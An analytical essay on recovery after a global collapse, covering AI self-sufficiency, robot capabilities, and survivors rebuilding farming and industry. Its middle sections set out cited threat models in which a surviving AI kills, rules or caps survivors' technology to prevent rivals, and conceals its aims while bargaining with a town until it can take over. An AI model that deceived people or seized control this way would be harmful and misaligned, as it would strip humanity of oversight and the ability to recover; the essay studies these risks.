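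Humanoid robots' abilities are still narrow. Xinhua's *China's humanoid robots face their real test on the factory floor* (2026) describes robots made by Aitu that separate pieces of fabric with 97% success, for one product and one type of cloth. Aitu's general manager says they cannot yet run a whole production process without people. Tide News' *Humanoid robots enter factories, at only 30% of human efficiency?* (2026) reports that in June the company's chief executive put their speed at 20–30% of a human worker's. A different robot in Xinhua's report is faster than a person at tapping holes in seat-belt parts, taking as little as 12.9 seconds against about 18.

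Unfamiliar surroundings are harder for robots, and a collapse would make many places unfamiliar. The American company Figure tested its robots on chores such as making beds and folding towels in 30 homes they had never seen. Salvador (2026) reports in *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* that the robots completed 56% of the trials, compared with 9% for a version trained without Figure's data on human behaviour. That is a large improvement, but robots that still fail nearly half of their trials on household chores are not ready to repair a substation in a burnt-out city.

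### When could AI become self-sufficient?

Cotra uses the term "self-sufficient AI" for AI that has the chips, power plants, factories, mines and robots to maintain and expand itself without human labour. Her test, given in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, is whether the AI systems could go on making more copies of themselves indefinitely if everyone suddenly died. To do that, they would need to replace worn-out equipment, build more of it, and find new materials when the old sources ran out.

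Whether an AI could keep running depends on what people have built as well as on how capable the AI is. An AI might be able to run a power station with robots, but if people were still doing that work when the collapse came, the robots might not be in place. Cotra thinks the AI industry would automate its own production within a couple of years of being able to.

In January 2026 she wrote that self-sufficient AI might exist within five years and was more likely than not within ten. In the Asterisk debate, Lee gives it less than a 10% chance of arriving within 20 years. His median estimate is 50 years, and he sees a 10–20% chance that it never arrives.

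Cotra and Lee disagree mainly about robots. Cotra suspects that poor control software limits robots more than poor hardware does, so better AI could make existing machines much more useful. She also thinks a superintelligence might bypass ordinary robots by designing tiny, self-reproducing machines that are partly biological. Lee thinks human hands are much better than robotic ones, and that human bodies, which heal and work for decades, may be very hard to match. He doubts a robot is worth buying if its elbow motor fails every week.

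Lee also draws on his reporting on robots. Six years before the debate, he saw small delivery robots working well on a university campus and expected them to be everywhere soon. The company behind the robots has grown, but they still aren't everywhere. Self-driving cars took a long time to go from handling 99% of situations to handling nearly all of them. Even with a good humanoid prototype, he expects that producing hundreds of millions of cheap, repairable robots would take another 10 to 20 years. Until then, companies will often find it cheaper to automate 99% of a job and pay a person to do the rest.

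If every factory, mine and power station still needed a few people, a collapse could stop them all, even if a surviving AI had impressive robots. Cotra hopes someone will map the whole production chain and count how many people it needs. Until someone does, neither forecast has much data behind it.

Lee says a rapid increase in the number of humanoid robots, even mediocre ones, would be a sign that he is wrong. The 2026 shipments look like the start of such an increase. If factories made 80,000 robots in 2026, in line with the highest count, and doubled production every year, the total would reach about ten million by the end of 2032. Cotra thinks an AI civilization of reasonable size would need millions of bodies, so there could be enough robots on her schedule. It is less clear whether they would be reliable enough, and the factory trials so far support Lee more than Cotra.

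### Starting from a small base

An AI might not need millions of robots to survive. Suppose an AI as capable as a brilliant human scientist has a chip, some solar panels and two robots. It could salvage another chip and more panels to run a second copy of itself, then build a third robot from scrap. If a robot broke, another could repair it. With enough time, the growing group of AIs and robots might reopen a mine or build a crude chip factory.

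Lee's objection about unreliable robots is weaker here. He accepts that an AI that needed only a thousand bodies could manage with robots that broke down every week, by constantly repairing or replacing them. The robots would still have to be good enough to find parts, move them and repair one another. Today's robots probably aren't good enough, and the AI would have to keep salvaging parts until it learned how to make motors, batteries and chips.

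People could do the physical work that an AI's robots couldn't. Cotra and Lee discuss an AI that directs unskilled workers through cameras and earpieces. Lee thinks this could become possible a decade or more before robots can do everything people do, though he hopes nobody would put up with it. He doubts that a few thousand people could sustain a whole AI civilization. Keeping one data centre running would take far fewer people, and survivors might agree to do it in return for food or medical advice.

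### Three possible outcomes

The AI would most likely stop running within years if it had no robots or willing helpers and drew its power from the grid. Most copies would stop when the grid failed, though a few with their own power supply might last until an essential part broke. Dormant copies could not run again until someone restored power.

**The AI persists at a low level.** It has a dam or a field of solar panels, a stock of chips, and enough robots or people for simple repairs. It cannot make new chips, so its computing capacity slowly shrinks as the old ones fail. With light use and plenty of spares, it might last for decades, long enough to affect survivors' first attempts to rebuild. Survivors might also want its chips and panels.

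**The AI grows.** To grow, the AI must make chips faster than they fail. If it makes *p* chips a year and a fraction *f* of its stock fails each year, the stock will level off at *p* ÷ *f*. If 9% fail each year, a workshop that makes 900 chips a year could sustain a stock of 10,000. To go beyond that, the AI would have to expand the workshop, along with the mines, power supply and robot factories it depends on. In a later post in Planned Obsolescence, Cotra calls the point at which machines can barely keep production going alone "adequacy". An AI at that stage would lose most of its output when people stopped working, but it could recover.

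If the collapse came in 2027, the AI would very probably die out or persist at a low level, because no existing robots could do every step from mining to chipmaking. By the late 2030s, an AI that grew after the collapse would be a serious possibility if Cotra is right, but still unlikely if Lee is. The outcome would also depend on the kind of catastrophe. In Cotra's test, a plague leaves every machine intact. An AI that could pass that test might still fail after a nuclear war that destroyed its factories and power lines.

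## Would a surviving AI stop people from rebuilding?

An AI that kept running after the collapse might ignore the survivors, help them or try to stop them. Nobody knows what its aims would be. But Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants a worldwide ban on building superintelligence, argues that most aims would give an AI the same reason to act against people. His post *But why would the AI kill us?* concerns a superintelligence that doesn't care about people either way. Applied to survivors, the argument goes like this:

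1. People who have built one superintelligence could eventually build another.
2. People alone may be no match for a superintelligence, but a second superintelligence with different aims could threaten the first.
3. An AI can pursue almost any aim more successfully if it has no rivals.
4. Taking away people's ability to build a rival would cost the AI less than preparing for whatever they might build.
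5. The AI therefore has a reason to take that ability away.

The idea is older than the post. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's prediction that an unfriendly superintelligence "would prevent us from replacing it or changing its preferences". MIRI's *The Problem* adds that a superintelligence would probably eliminate all its rivals if it had an easy way to do so.

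Soares goes further and concludes that the AI would kill everyone. He thinks this would be easier than watching "clever antagonists" who kept trying to get around the surveillance.

That step is less convincing after a collapse. Soares has in mind a society that has just built one superintelligence and still has the factories to build another. Survivors might need decades to restart chip factories, even if the buildings were intact. The AI could use that time to strengthen its position, and it would have little need to watch people who had no chips.

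The claim that almost any goal would give an AI reason to remove rivals also rests more on reasoning than on observation. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) reports the common view that power, resources and survival would help an AI achieve nearly any goal. But it also cites a 2023 review of the evidence on power-seeking AI, in which Rose Hadshar found it hard to be extremely confident either that the existential risk is large or that there is none.

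### Competition for land and energy

People would also be using things the AI could use. Soares recalls that burning the living matter on a square metre of land releases about ten times as much energy as sunlight delivers there in a day, though he hasn't checked the figure in years. If he is right, burning every forest and field on Earth would give the AI about as much energy as that land gets from the sun in ten days. That might matter to an AI in a great hurry, but it would matter little to one planning for the next million years.

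His stronger point is that an AI would freeze the Earth, even without attacking anyone, if it surrounded the Sun with solar collectors (a Dyson sphere).

These motives have little to do with what people build. If a village with ox-drawn ploughs were in the way of a solar farm, the AI would clear it whether or not anyone there knew about computers. A smaller AI would compete with its neighbours for particular resources, such as a working dam, a stock of copper or a warehouse of old chips.

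### Would survivors be worth the trouble?

A superintelligence with most of the world's computers would face little threat from an AI that survivors trained on a few salvaged machines. It could also keep improving while the survivors relearned how to make chips. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who helped develop methods for training AI on human feedback, similarly argued in reply to Soares that even a moderately advanced civilization could keep the chance of serious trouble from people well below one in a billion using much less than a trillionth of its resources.

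Christiano guesses that killing everyone would increase an AI's resources by between a trillionth and a billionth. A trillionth of humanity's yearly income is about $100, and people already spend far more than that on preserving the environment. In his notes for Redwood Research, Greenblatt reaches a similar estimate but distinguishes between ways of sparing people. Scanning their brains and keeping them as software might take about a trillionth of the AI's eventual resources. Keeping their bodies alive in shelters would take more, and keeping the Earth habitable would take more still.

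Those differences are tiny to the AI, but they determine whether people can recover. An AI that spared people using as few resources as possible would put them in a computer or a shelter, and they couldn't rebuild anything from there.

The low cost of sparing people is not in itself a reason to do it, as Yudkowsky argues in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*. The share of the Sun's light that reaches the Earth is

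share = *R*² ÷ 4*d*²

where *R* is the Earth's radius, about 6,400 kilometres, and *d* is its distance from the Sun, about 150 million kilometres. The share comes to roughly 4.5 parts in ten billion. For Bernard Arnault, whose fortune Yudkowsky puts at $170 billion, the same share would be about $77. Arnault could easily afford to send a stranger $77, but he won't do it just because he can afford to.

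Christiano and Greenblatt accept that the AI would also need some slight motive. But even if it had one, their argument about cost mainly shows that people might live. It does much less to show that they could rebuild. Let *p* be the chance that a free society would eventually harm the AI's projects, *L* the share of its resources the AI would then lose, and *c* the share it would spend on preventing this. An AI that gave people's freedom no weight would gain by restricting them whenever

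*p* × *L* > *c*

An AI powerful enough to face almost no threat from people could probably also restrict them using very few of its resources, so even a tiny threat could be worth preventing. Suppose the survivors, if left alone, had a one-in-a-million chance of causing the AI to lose a thousandth of its resources. The expected loss would be a billionth of its resources. If policing the survivors took a trillionth, the AI would use about a thousand times less than it expected to lose by leaving them alone.

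One of Soares's readers argues that several superintelligent guards for every person would use little energy compared with that person's own body. If so, Soares is probably wrong that a dominant AI would find killing people easier than watching them, but survivors would still spend their lives under guard.

### If the AI cared slightly, or needed workers

Soares thinks making an AI care even a tiny bit about people is almost as hard as the whole alignment problem. He finds it moderately likely that an AI would care about something resembling people, but he expects such an AI to replace people with a version it liked better, much as people who set out to preserve nature might redesign it to remove wild animals' suffering.

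Greenblatt finds slight kindness more natural. He argues that AI systems might give some weight to what other intelligent beings want because people do, even if the systems' developers did little to ensure it. Van Belle (2026), in *Moral Attitudes of Sentient ASI towards Humanity and Implications for AGI Development*, suggests a more self-interested motive. A sentient superintelligence might treat people well in the hope that its own, more capable successors would treat it well too. Van Belle is highly confident in this idea but acknowledges that none of the paper's proposed principles has empirical evidence behind it.

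A slight preference might also never lead to action. Someone who mildly enjoys opera may never buy a ticket, because there is always something they would rather do that evening. Greenblatt accepts that some preferences work this way, but by slight caring he means caring enough to make the small sacrifice required.

The answer also depends on what the AI cares about. An AI that cared only about people's survival or comfort could still forbid them to build computers. Survivors would be free to rebuild only if the AI cared about their wishes enough to accept some risk to itself.

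Economics seems to offer another reason for hope. Under David Ricardo's law of comparative advantage, two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything. In Yudkowsky's example, trading hot dogs and buns saves the more productive country one of its 26 hours of work and the less productive country five of its 50. So an AI might gain by trading with survivors even if its robots did every job better.

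Under the law of comparative advantage, both sides can gain from trade, but one side may gain more by taking the other's land. Europeans in the Americas often preferred to take the land. MIRI adds the example of horses, whose numbers fell once cars could do their work, because their labour was no longer worth the cost of keeping them. Trade would therefore protect people only while the AI valued what they made more than what it could do with their fields and sunlight.

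### When would suppression begin?

If the AI only wanted to prevent a rival superintelligence, it would have no reason to interfere with farming or steam power, because people with only those technologies could not build a computer. Adding railways, antibiotics and electric light would not bring them much closer. The danger to the AI would begin when people manufactured chips and become serious when they started to assemble large computers.

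MIRI proposes that governments stop people from building superintelligence by tracking the relevant hardware and restricting advanced AI work to a limited number of monitored sites. A surviving AI with the same goal might need to control the same things, and it could use the same methods without a treaty.

Old chips are an exception to this timetable because survivors could salvage processors long before they could make any. A cautious AI might therefore collect or destroy the old stock straight after the collapse, then leave people alone for generations. A society might spend a century rebuilding its railways and power stations and learn of the limit only when the AI destroyed its first chip workshop.

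The AI might also stop people well before they could make chips. A small laboratory is easier to hide than the plants that supply it with power and pure silicon, so an AI that didn't trust its surveillance might ban those plants instead. It would also have reason to forbid nuclear weapons, which could destroy its power stations.

If the AI set the limit just below chipmaking, survivors might have roughly the technology of 1950, including tractors, refrigerators and penicillin. That would be far better than what they had after the collapse, but it wouldn't be recovery. If the AI also banned nuclear weapons, the society would not meet even Cooper's definition, though it would stay out of the time of perils as long as the AI enforced the ban.

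### Four policies

**Extermination** requires the most force at the start and the least surveillance afterward. The AI would have to find small groups in mountains, forests and islands, and keep looking until it was certain it had found them all. Or it might settle for keeping the population too small and scattered to support industry. The companion website to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* treats survival under a superintelligence as a niche possibility, and its page *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?* calls extinction "overwhelmingly more likely". That judgement depends on the AI expanding without limit and caring nothing for people, and the case for it is much weaker if the AI is small or patient.

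**A ceiling on technology.** The AI lets people live as they like but destroys any technology above a certain level. It would need satellites or sensors that could recognize a chip factory, and enough weapons or robots to destroy one occasionally. Most people might never see it act. The AI would have to keep enforcing the limit, because a single lapse could give people time to build something that could threaten it. Soares gives a low but unspecified probability to humanity ending up "shackled forever to a low tech level", though he is writing about AI takeover in general. A collapse would make the limit easier to impose, since the AI would only have to stop people from regaining technology they had lost.

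A ceiling is the most reversible form of suppression because survivors would still have their farms, schools and lower-level industry. If the AI later broke down, they could resume rebuilding from where it had stopped them.

Under **permanent rule**, the AI governs people and decides what they may have. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* argues that a comfortable version of this is a likely outcome of current AI development. An AI with an overwhelming advantage could keep people safe, well supplied and harmless using very little of its resources. It would only have to care about them as much as people might care about a civilization of intelligent octopuses, which most of us wouldn't want to wipe out if sparing it took little effort and carried no risk. The post estimates that about four billion galaxies are within reach and that humanity will get only a sliver of them.

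A reader of the post calls this balance fragile, because people would die out if the AI valued them slightly less, and it would share power with them if it valued them slightly more. The post places the main danger before the AI has an overwhelming advantage. A collapse also seems most likely then, while people can still fight back and the AI cannot be generous without risking its position.

An AI might also rule for profit. Thompson (2025), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, imagines a selfish AI that wants what people produce. If it takes everything, people will have neither the means nor the motive to produce more. A patient AI would therefore behave like a calculating dictator and take only part. Suppose survivors make 100 units a year. The AI can take all 100 once and ruin them, or take 30 every year. If it values each year's income at a fraction *d* of the previous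 year's, the yearly tribute is worth

30 + 30*d* + 30*d*² + … = 30 ÷ (1 − *d*)

which is more than 100 if *d* is above 0.7. Such an AI would gain from better harvests and working railways, so it might even help people rebuild them. It could still forbid chips, or allow people to make them only under its supervision.

Thompson argues that even an AI with no lasting stake in people might have to bargain with them, because it cannot steal goods that don't exist yet. People could threaten to produce only what they needed to survive unless it paid them in advance. After a collapse, many survivors would already be producing little more than that, so the threat would be easy to carry out, but the AI would lose little if they did. Both arguments also fail once robots can make the same goods more cheaply, because the AI would then gain more from the land than from the people on it.

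A society can now change its laws or build a new industry, even if few of its members have much influence alone. If the AI took away that ability and never gave up control, the loss would be an existential catastrophe, however comfortable people were. *Gradual Disempowerment Might Not Be So Bad* (2025) points out that nearly every individual already lives with decisions they can't influence, so handing control to AI might make little practical difference to most of them. This may be true of a farmer's daily life, but it doesn't address society's loss of the ability to recover.

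**Neglect** means that the AI takes no interest in people at all. *Wouldn't AI takeover leave survivors?* discusses forecasters who thought an AI might not bother to hunt down remote communities, at least while they showed no sign of rebuilding. But an AI that applied that condition would be imposing a ceiling on rebuilding, because it would have to keep watching for such signs. Neglect requires an AI that is confident of beating any rival, has left for other planets, or doesn't mind losing. It also requires the AI's industry to stay small enough that people can keep living beside it.

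Yudkowsky thinks such easygoing superintelligences are unlikely. He argues that if OpenAI made an AI that wandered off into the woods with a solar panel and bothered nobody, the company would call it a failure and build another. After a collapse, there might be no company left to do that, so the AI in the woods could be the only one still running. Survivors might not learn of it for years.

| Policy | Surveillance | Force | Prospects for recovery |
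|---|---|---|---|
| Extermination | A thorough search, then little | Overwhelming at first | None |
| Ceiling on technology | Permanent, focused on chips and large industry | Occasional | Partial; could resume if the AI failed |
| Permanent rule | Constant and close | Small if people cannot resist | None while it lasts, though people might live well |
| Neglect | None | None on purpose, but industry could still kill people | Possible if the planet remains habitable |

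Nobody has estimated how likely each policy is, and an AI could switch between them. It might neglect people for a century, impose a ceiling on their technology when they began to make chips, and later clear them off the land when it wanted the space.

### An AI too weak to dominate

Most of this discussion assumes an AI that could enforce its decisions. An AI that survived on electricity from a dam and a shrinking stock of chips would have little power to stop people from rebuilding, and it might need their help to replace a pump. It would also be the most threatened by rebuilt industry, since people with radios, vehicles and explosives could find it and switch it off.

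A weak AI has more to gain from killing people than a dominant AI does, but Greenblatt notes that a weak AI might also need human allies for a while. As AI Impacts argues, killing everyone would probably doom the AI too, though it might still attack one community while depending on another.

According to *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), an AI that still needed human labour could pay people to do tasks, secretly influence their leaders or break into important infrastructure. It would also have reason to hide its real aims. A surviving AI could present itself to a hungry town as a doctor and engineer, and its advice might be excellent. In return it could ask for repairs, more solar panels and eventually a workshop to make chips.

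Such an arrangement could speed up recovery considerably. How long it lasted would depend on whether the town could punish the AI for breaking its word. Thompson's simplest model covers this case. The AI gets a payoff *S* if it steals and goes unpunished, *E* if it trades honestly, and −*P* if it steals and people punish it, where

*S* > *E* > −*P*

The AI will trade if it expects to be punished for stealing, and steal otherwise. People will carry out the punishment only if doing so harms them less than tolerating the theft. At first the town could disconnect the AI from the dam. Ten years later, if the AI ran the hospital and the water supply, disconnecting it might kill more people than the theft would. The threat would then no longer be believable, even though the town could still disconnect the AI.

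The partnership would be more dangerous if the AI was also becoming self-sufficient. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* warns that a deal would probably hold only until the AI could take over. The town would be safest if it kept its own power supply and doctors and refused to build the workshop. But those precautions would slow its recovery, and a neighbouring town might accept the AI's offer in full.

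### Several AIs with different aims

Several AIs might survive in different places. Each would then already have rivals, so the chance that people would one day build another would matter less to it than to an AI that survived alone.

Readers of Soares's post disagree about whether this would help people. One argues that the AIs could agree to divide the world among themselves and leave humanity out of the negotiations. Another compares them to the colonial powers, which fought one another constantly and still conquered most of the people they met. A third replies that coordination is hard for everyone, and that there is no obvious reason why AIs would cooperate more easily with one another than with people.

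Christiano considers conflict between AIs the most likely reason for people to die after a takeover. If several AIs are racing, one that expands a few days sooner might capture a much larger share of what they are competing for. The short delay needed to spare people could therefore make an AI lose the race, though it would hardly matter to an AI with no rivals. Soares doubts that such contests would last long, because he expects a single AI to gain a decisive advantage.

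Thompson is more hopeful about competition. If rival AIs want what people produce, and people can move between territories, an AI that takes too much will lose its population to a milder neighbour. In Thompson's model, the worst outcome occurs only if people can neither punish the AI nor leave, and the AI considers only the short term. After a collapse, leaving might mean walking hundreds of kilometres with little food, so in practice many survivors would be trapped. Competition would most help people who lived near a border, and only if the AIs still wanted their labour.

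An AI with rivals could even benefit from human industry. It might give one group of survivors machines and instructions so that they could produce what it needed to fight those rivals. The group would regain technology quickly, but would be drawn into the AI's war.

A truce might hinder recovery more than the war. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* suggests that AI systems about as capable as people, or somewhat more so, might try to halt the development of superintelligence because they don't know how to make it safe for themselves. They could lose control of a successor, as people had lost control of them. To make the halt last, they would also have to stop survivors from building superintelligence.

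## Could survivors restart farming and industry?

Survivors might face no interference from AI, because people destroyed it, it broke down, or it ignores them. They would still have to feed themselves, pass on enough skills to make tools, and rebuild industry from whatever the catastrophe left. Most of the few researchers who have studied whether people could do this expect them to succeed eventually, but these researchers rely heavily on one another's work.

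### How few people would be enough?

In a post on whether a collapse could lead directly to extinction, Rodriguez estimates that 100 to 1,000 people, with a reasonable balance of the sexes, would have enough genetic diversity to repopulate the Earth. A smaller group wouldn't necessarily die out, but it would suffer more inherited disease. Rodriguez notes that today's ten million Ashkenazi Jews descend from about 350 people who lived 600 to 800 years ago, and that their numbers grew quickly despite high rates of several genetic diseases.

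A starship's crew, like a small group of survivors, might have to last for centuries without newcomers. In *Computing the minimal crew*, Marin and Beluffi (2018) simulated a 6,300-year voyage during which a disaster killed 30% of the people aboard. A founding crew of 98 was enough for every simulated voyage to succeed. However, this result depends on rules few survivors would accept. The ship's managers count the crew every year, decide whether couples may have children, and stop relatives from having them together. With 25 founding couples and a complete ban on inbreeding, about half the voyages failed.

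The birth rate mattered even more than the size of the crew. When the rules fixed the average at two children per woman, a crew of 150 died out about a tenth of the way through the voyage, and a crew of 14,000 around year 1300. Some people are infertile or die young, so two children per woman are not quite enough to replace each generation. *HERITAGE* (2017), which introduced the same computer model, tested an anthropologist's proposal for a crew of 150 to 180 who would have few children and have them late. After 200 years, about 56 people were left, and a fifth of them were inbred enough to harm their health.

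Survivors with empty farmland around them could have as many children as they could feed. They could also marry into other groups, which would help a great deal. In simulations described in *World ships* (2020), every closed group eventually died out because it ended up with the wrong mix of ages and sexes, though larger groups lasted longer.

A group large enough to have healthy grandchildren may still be too small to support a blacksmith. *Minimum Number of Settlers for Survival on Another Planet* (Salotti, 2020) compares the hours of work survival requires with the hours people have available. Larger groups do better because they can share what they build. Suppose keeping a forge going takes 200 hours of work a week, however many people use it. That is 20 hours each for ten people, but 12 minutes each for a thousand.

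Nobody has calculated how many survivors on Earth it would take to restart farming and industry. Dartnell, who wrote *The Knowledge*, told the careers non-profit 80,000 Hours that a society needs thousands or tens of thousands of people. The lowest estimate that the writer Zach Weinersmith found for a self-sufficient Mars settlement was 100,000, even with much better robots than today's. Survivors on Earth would need fewer people because they would have air, soil and scrap metal.

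They would probably also live in many separate groups, and humanity would die out only if all of them failed. If each of *n* groups has a probability *q* of dying out, and their fates are independent, then

P(extinction) = *q*^*n*

Rodriguez considers a catastrophe that leaves 800,000 people. If they live in 800 groups of 1,000, and each group has a 99% chance of dying out, the chance of human extinction is only about 1 in 3,000. With 80 groups of 10,000 and the same 99%, it is 45%, though she thinks groups that large would be much more likely to survive. These calculations assume that each group's fate is independent, but a nuclear winter would hurt every group's harvest at once. Overall, she guesses that extinction becomes more likely than not somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000 survivors. A collapse that left two billion people, or even eight million, would be far above that range.

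### Food and skills in the first years

Survivors would at first live on what the old society had left behind, during what Dartnell calls the grace period. The more people had died, the longer this period would last. Rodriguez estimates that half of humanity would finish the food in the world's shops and grain reserves within a couple of weeks, even with perfect rationing (Wiblin and Harris, 2021, *Luisa Rodriguez on why global catastrophes seem unlikely to kill us all*). If only 1% of people were left, the same stocks could last for years.

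After that, people who already farm without machines would be the most valuable. Rodriguez estimates one to two billion people are subsistence farmers. She expects more than 50 million people would still have the skills, land and supplies to feed themselves after a catastrophe that killed half of humanity. City people who fled to unfamiliar country would find it much harder to feed themselves. In the 19th century, more than 100 well-equipped men of the Franklin expedition died in the Arctic, where the Inuit had lived for generations, because they didn't know how to hunt there.

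Rodriguez thinks survivors would work together, because sociologists find little looting or violence after hurricanes and tsunamis, and because a person can grow much more food in a group than alone. She also cites Hiroshima, where trains were running by about the second day after the atomic bomb and engineers restored power to the surviving homes within about a month. But Hiroshima could get repair crews and supplies from the rest of Japan. After a global collapse there might be no such help, so the example is better evidence of how people behave than of how quickly they could rebuild.

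The most useful knowledge is much more widespread than the most specialized, so a catastrophe could kill every brain surgeon without killing everyone who knows that germs cause disease. Rodriguez thinks some critical jobs would certainly lose all their experts if 99.99% of people died, though she couldn't identify which ones. One difficulty is that no single person knows how to run a power grid.

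Small groups also lose skills. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich compares teaching to photocopying, because most pupils end up a little less skilled than their teacher. In a large population, a few pupils surpass the teacher and others copy them. A group of a few hundred may go a generation without such a pupil, and the skill decays. People in the Torres Islands of Vanuatu lost the ability to build seaworthy canoes this way, which left them stranded. So groups of survivors would need to stay in contact to keep their skills, as well as to find spouses.

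### From seeds to electricity

Rodriguez's draft on recovery summarizes the route back to industry in Dartnell's *The Knowledge*. That route begins with seeds, because many farms now sow high-yielding hybrids, which farmers can't simply replant from saved seed. Survivors would need older varieties, from seed vaults or from farmers who still grow them.

Survivors could fertilize the soil with manure for nitrogen, wood ash for potassium and crushed bones for phosphorus, and rotate their crops to keep it fertile. With ploughs and seed drills, one farm worker could then feed five other people, about as many as in Britain after its agricultural revolution. Those five could become smiths, potters, teachers and chemists. Until farming reaches that level, nearly everyone has to grow food and few people can do other work.

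Metal would be easy to find at first. Gizmodo's *Everything You Need to Know to Rebuild Civilization from Scratch*, a book extract, explains how to work it. Iron softens when hot, so a smith can use iron tools to make more iron tools. To harden steel, the smith heats it until it no longer attracts a magnet, then plunges it into water or oil. This leaves the steel brittle, so the smith reheats it more gently to make it less likely to shatter.

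To make machines, survivors could start by lining a metal bucket with clay, filling it with charcoal and blowing air through it. The fire would be hot enough to melt scrap aluminium, which they could pour into moulds of sand and clay. In the 1980s a machinist used this method to build a metalworking shop from little more than clay, sand, charcoal and scrap. The first machine to make is a lathe, which spins a piece of metal against a cutting tool. A half-built lathe can make its own missing parts, and a finished one can make parts for a milling machine, which can make almost anything else. The hardest part to make from nothing is a long screw with an even thread. The first precise metal screws took 200 to 300 years of gradual improvement, so finding one in a ruined factory could save a lot of time.

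Much of the chemistry also starts with things that are easy to find. Roasting limestone or seashells produces quicklime for mortar and concrete. Ash provides the alkali for soap and paper. Dartnell made glass in a weekend from beach sand, shells and soda ash. Glass can be made into lenses for microscopes, which let people see for themselves what causes infection. Baking wood in a sealed container drives off vapours that condense into fuel, solvents and pitch. Sulphuric acid is harder to make but essential for fertilizer, batteries and explosives. Survivors could get the sulphur from pyrite, a common mineral.

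The generators for Dartnell's windmills and waterwheels would be fairly simple to build once someone understood magnets and copper wire. During the war in Bosnia, people built floating river generators from car parts. Researchers who fitted a generator to a traditional windmill got more than 50,000 kilowatt-hours a year. The average European uses about 40,000 kilowatt-hours of energy a year, so a town of 1,000 people would need about 800 such windmills to live that way. A recovering town could manage with far less energy, but it would be poor by modern standards.

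Smelting and cement-making need intense heat, which windmills don't easily supply. Charcoal could provide it, as it does for part of Brazil's steel industry, and the forests that would soon grow back over abandoned farms could supply the wood. How much coal and oil survivors could still reach is a separate question.

Dartnell admitted to 80,000 Hours that his book uses "sleights of hand" that make some steps look easier than they are. It covers all of mathematics in one footnote. He and his students have tried some of the techniques, but nobody has tested the whole sequence, which would take a large community years or generations. He has tried to interest television companies in leaving a group of engineers on an island for a year, so far without success.

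The route also stops well short of recovery. Dartnell doubts that a society could skip from windmills to solar panels, because the panels need silicon almost as pure as that in computer chips. A society that completed every step described here might resemble an industrial country of about 1900, with some later additions such as oral rehydration therapy and penicillin.

### What history shows

Farming began independently in several parts of the world within a few thousand years of one another, soon after the last ice age ended about 11,700 years ago and the climate became warmer and steadier. This suggests that people will take up farming almost anywhere the climate allows. In *Rebuilding after apocalypse* (2025), a compilation of interviews from 80,000 Hours, the philosopher Toby Ord says that civilization has arisen independently more than five times, so he finds it hard to believe that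 the chance of its returning would be as low as 10%.

Industrialization has begun independently only once, in 18th-century Britain. This is weaker evidence than it seems that industrialization is rare, because ideas and goods already travelled the world, and other countries copied Britain before they could have industrialized by themselves. Other societies may also have come close. Rome had growing trade, rising coal production and property rights that encouraged investment. Under the Northern Song dynasty, from 960 to 1127, China had blast furnaces, movable-type printing and water-powered textile machinery, and the number of registered households nearly tripled in 120 years. This growth stalled in the 13th century.

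Historians disagree about whether Rome or China could have industrialized. Some think a growing market of people with money to spend was enough, in which case Rome and China were unlucky. Others think industry also needed abundant natural resources, such as those an empire could extract. A third group adds institutions and a culture that rewarded invention, along with Britain's cheap coal and high wages, which made it worth replacing workers with machines. If they are right, the combination might be rare.

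History also offers examples of recovery, but how long it took depends on what one measures. The Greeks stopped writing when their Bronze Age palaces fell around 1200 BC and took roughly 400 years to start again. Roman builders' skill with concrete largely disappeared until 1824, even though people could still examine the Pantheon. The city of Rome had perhaps a million people under the early emperors and didn't reach that size again until the 20th century, although Chinese cities had done so long before. By contrast, the Black Death killed between a quarter and a half of Europeans, according to a video script by A Happier World that draws on MacAskill's book, and did little harm to technology. Europe's population recovered in about two centuries.

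Ord doubts that such cases tell us much, because they were all local. When the western Roman Empire broke up, the eastern half carried on and China was unaffected. The Greeks learned their new alphabet from the Phoenicians, but survivors of a worldwide collapse might have no such neighbors to learn from. They would still have books, since paper can last for centuries in a dry climate, and Rodriguez counts about 80,000 libraries in countries that have very dry regions and would probably stay out of a nuclear war.

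### Rodriguez's estimate

Rodriguez starts from a pessimistic case in which survivors lose both industry and farming. She assumes they would take up farming again within years if the climate allowed, and asks how long industry would take to follow. The first time, it took about 10,000 years. She treats industrialization as an event that is equally likely in any year, so that

P(industry within *t* years) = 1 − e^(−*t*/*m*)

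where *m* is the average wait. Her central case has an average of 10,000 years and a 90% range of 500 to 30,000. In her pessimistic case, Britain was lucky and only 10% of reruns of history would have industrialized so soon. The average wait is then about 90,000 years.

The central case contains a small mistake. She says she set the curve so that half of all reruns industrialize by the time Britain did. But with an average wait of 10,000 years, 1 − e^(−1), or 63%, would do so within 10,000 years. For half to do so, the average wait would have to be about 14,400 years, with a 90% range of about 740 to 43,000 years. The correction changes her conclusions little. The shape of the curve is a more serious weakness, because it implies that a society with printing presses and blast furnaces is no more likely to industrialize next year than one that has just planted its first field.

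She then estimates how much faster or slower things would go the second time.

| What would be different | Effect on speed |
|---|---|
| Fewer easy natural resources, but many leftover machines and materials | 0.5–1.5 times |
| Knowledge in books | 1.1–2 times |
| Faster population growth | 1.1–3 times |
| Surviving institutions and values, such as property rights and the scientific method | 5–10 times |
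| Distrust of technology | 0.9–1 times |
| All of these multiplied together | 2.7–90 times |

According to a footnote in the draft, she added these figures, but only multiplying them gives her result, which she rounds to 3–90 times. Dividing the average waits by this factor gives new averages of 100 to 3,700 years in the central case and 1,000 to 33,000 years in the pessimistic one. An unlucky civilization could take much longer than the average.

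Most of the estimated speedup comes from institutions and values, the factor Rodriguez herself calls very speculative. Without it, the other factors multiply to between 0.5 and 9, and the central case becomes about 1,100 to 18,000 years. At the slow end, rebuilding would take nearly twice as long as it did the first time.

Her probability of success comes from a race between recovery and extinction. If recovery takes *T* years on average and humanity has a probability *r* of dying out in any year, then

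P(recovery comes first) = 1 ÷ (1 + *T* × *r*)

Rodriguez doesn't print this formula, but it reproduces her table. For *r* she uses 1 in 870,000, a limit on natural extinction risk that other researchers derived from how long the genus *Homo* has existed. An average wait of 30,000 years gives 97%, and a wait of 100 years gives 99.99%. Those are the ends of her published range. (The 33,000 years she states would give 96%, so she seems to have used the rounded figure of 3 here.)

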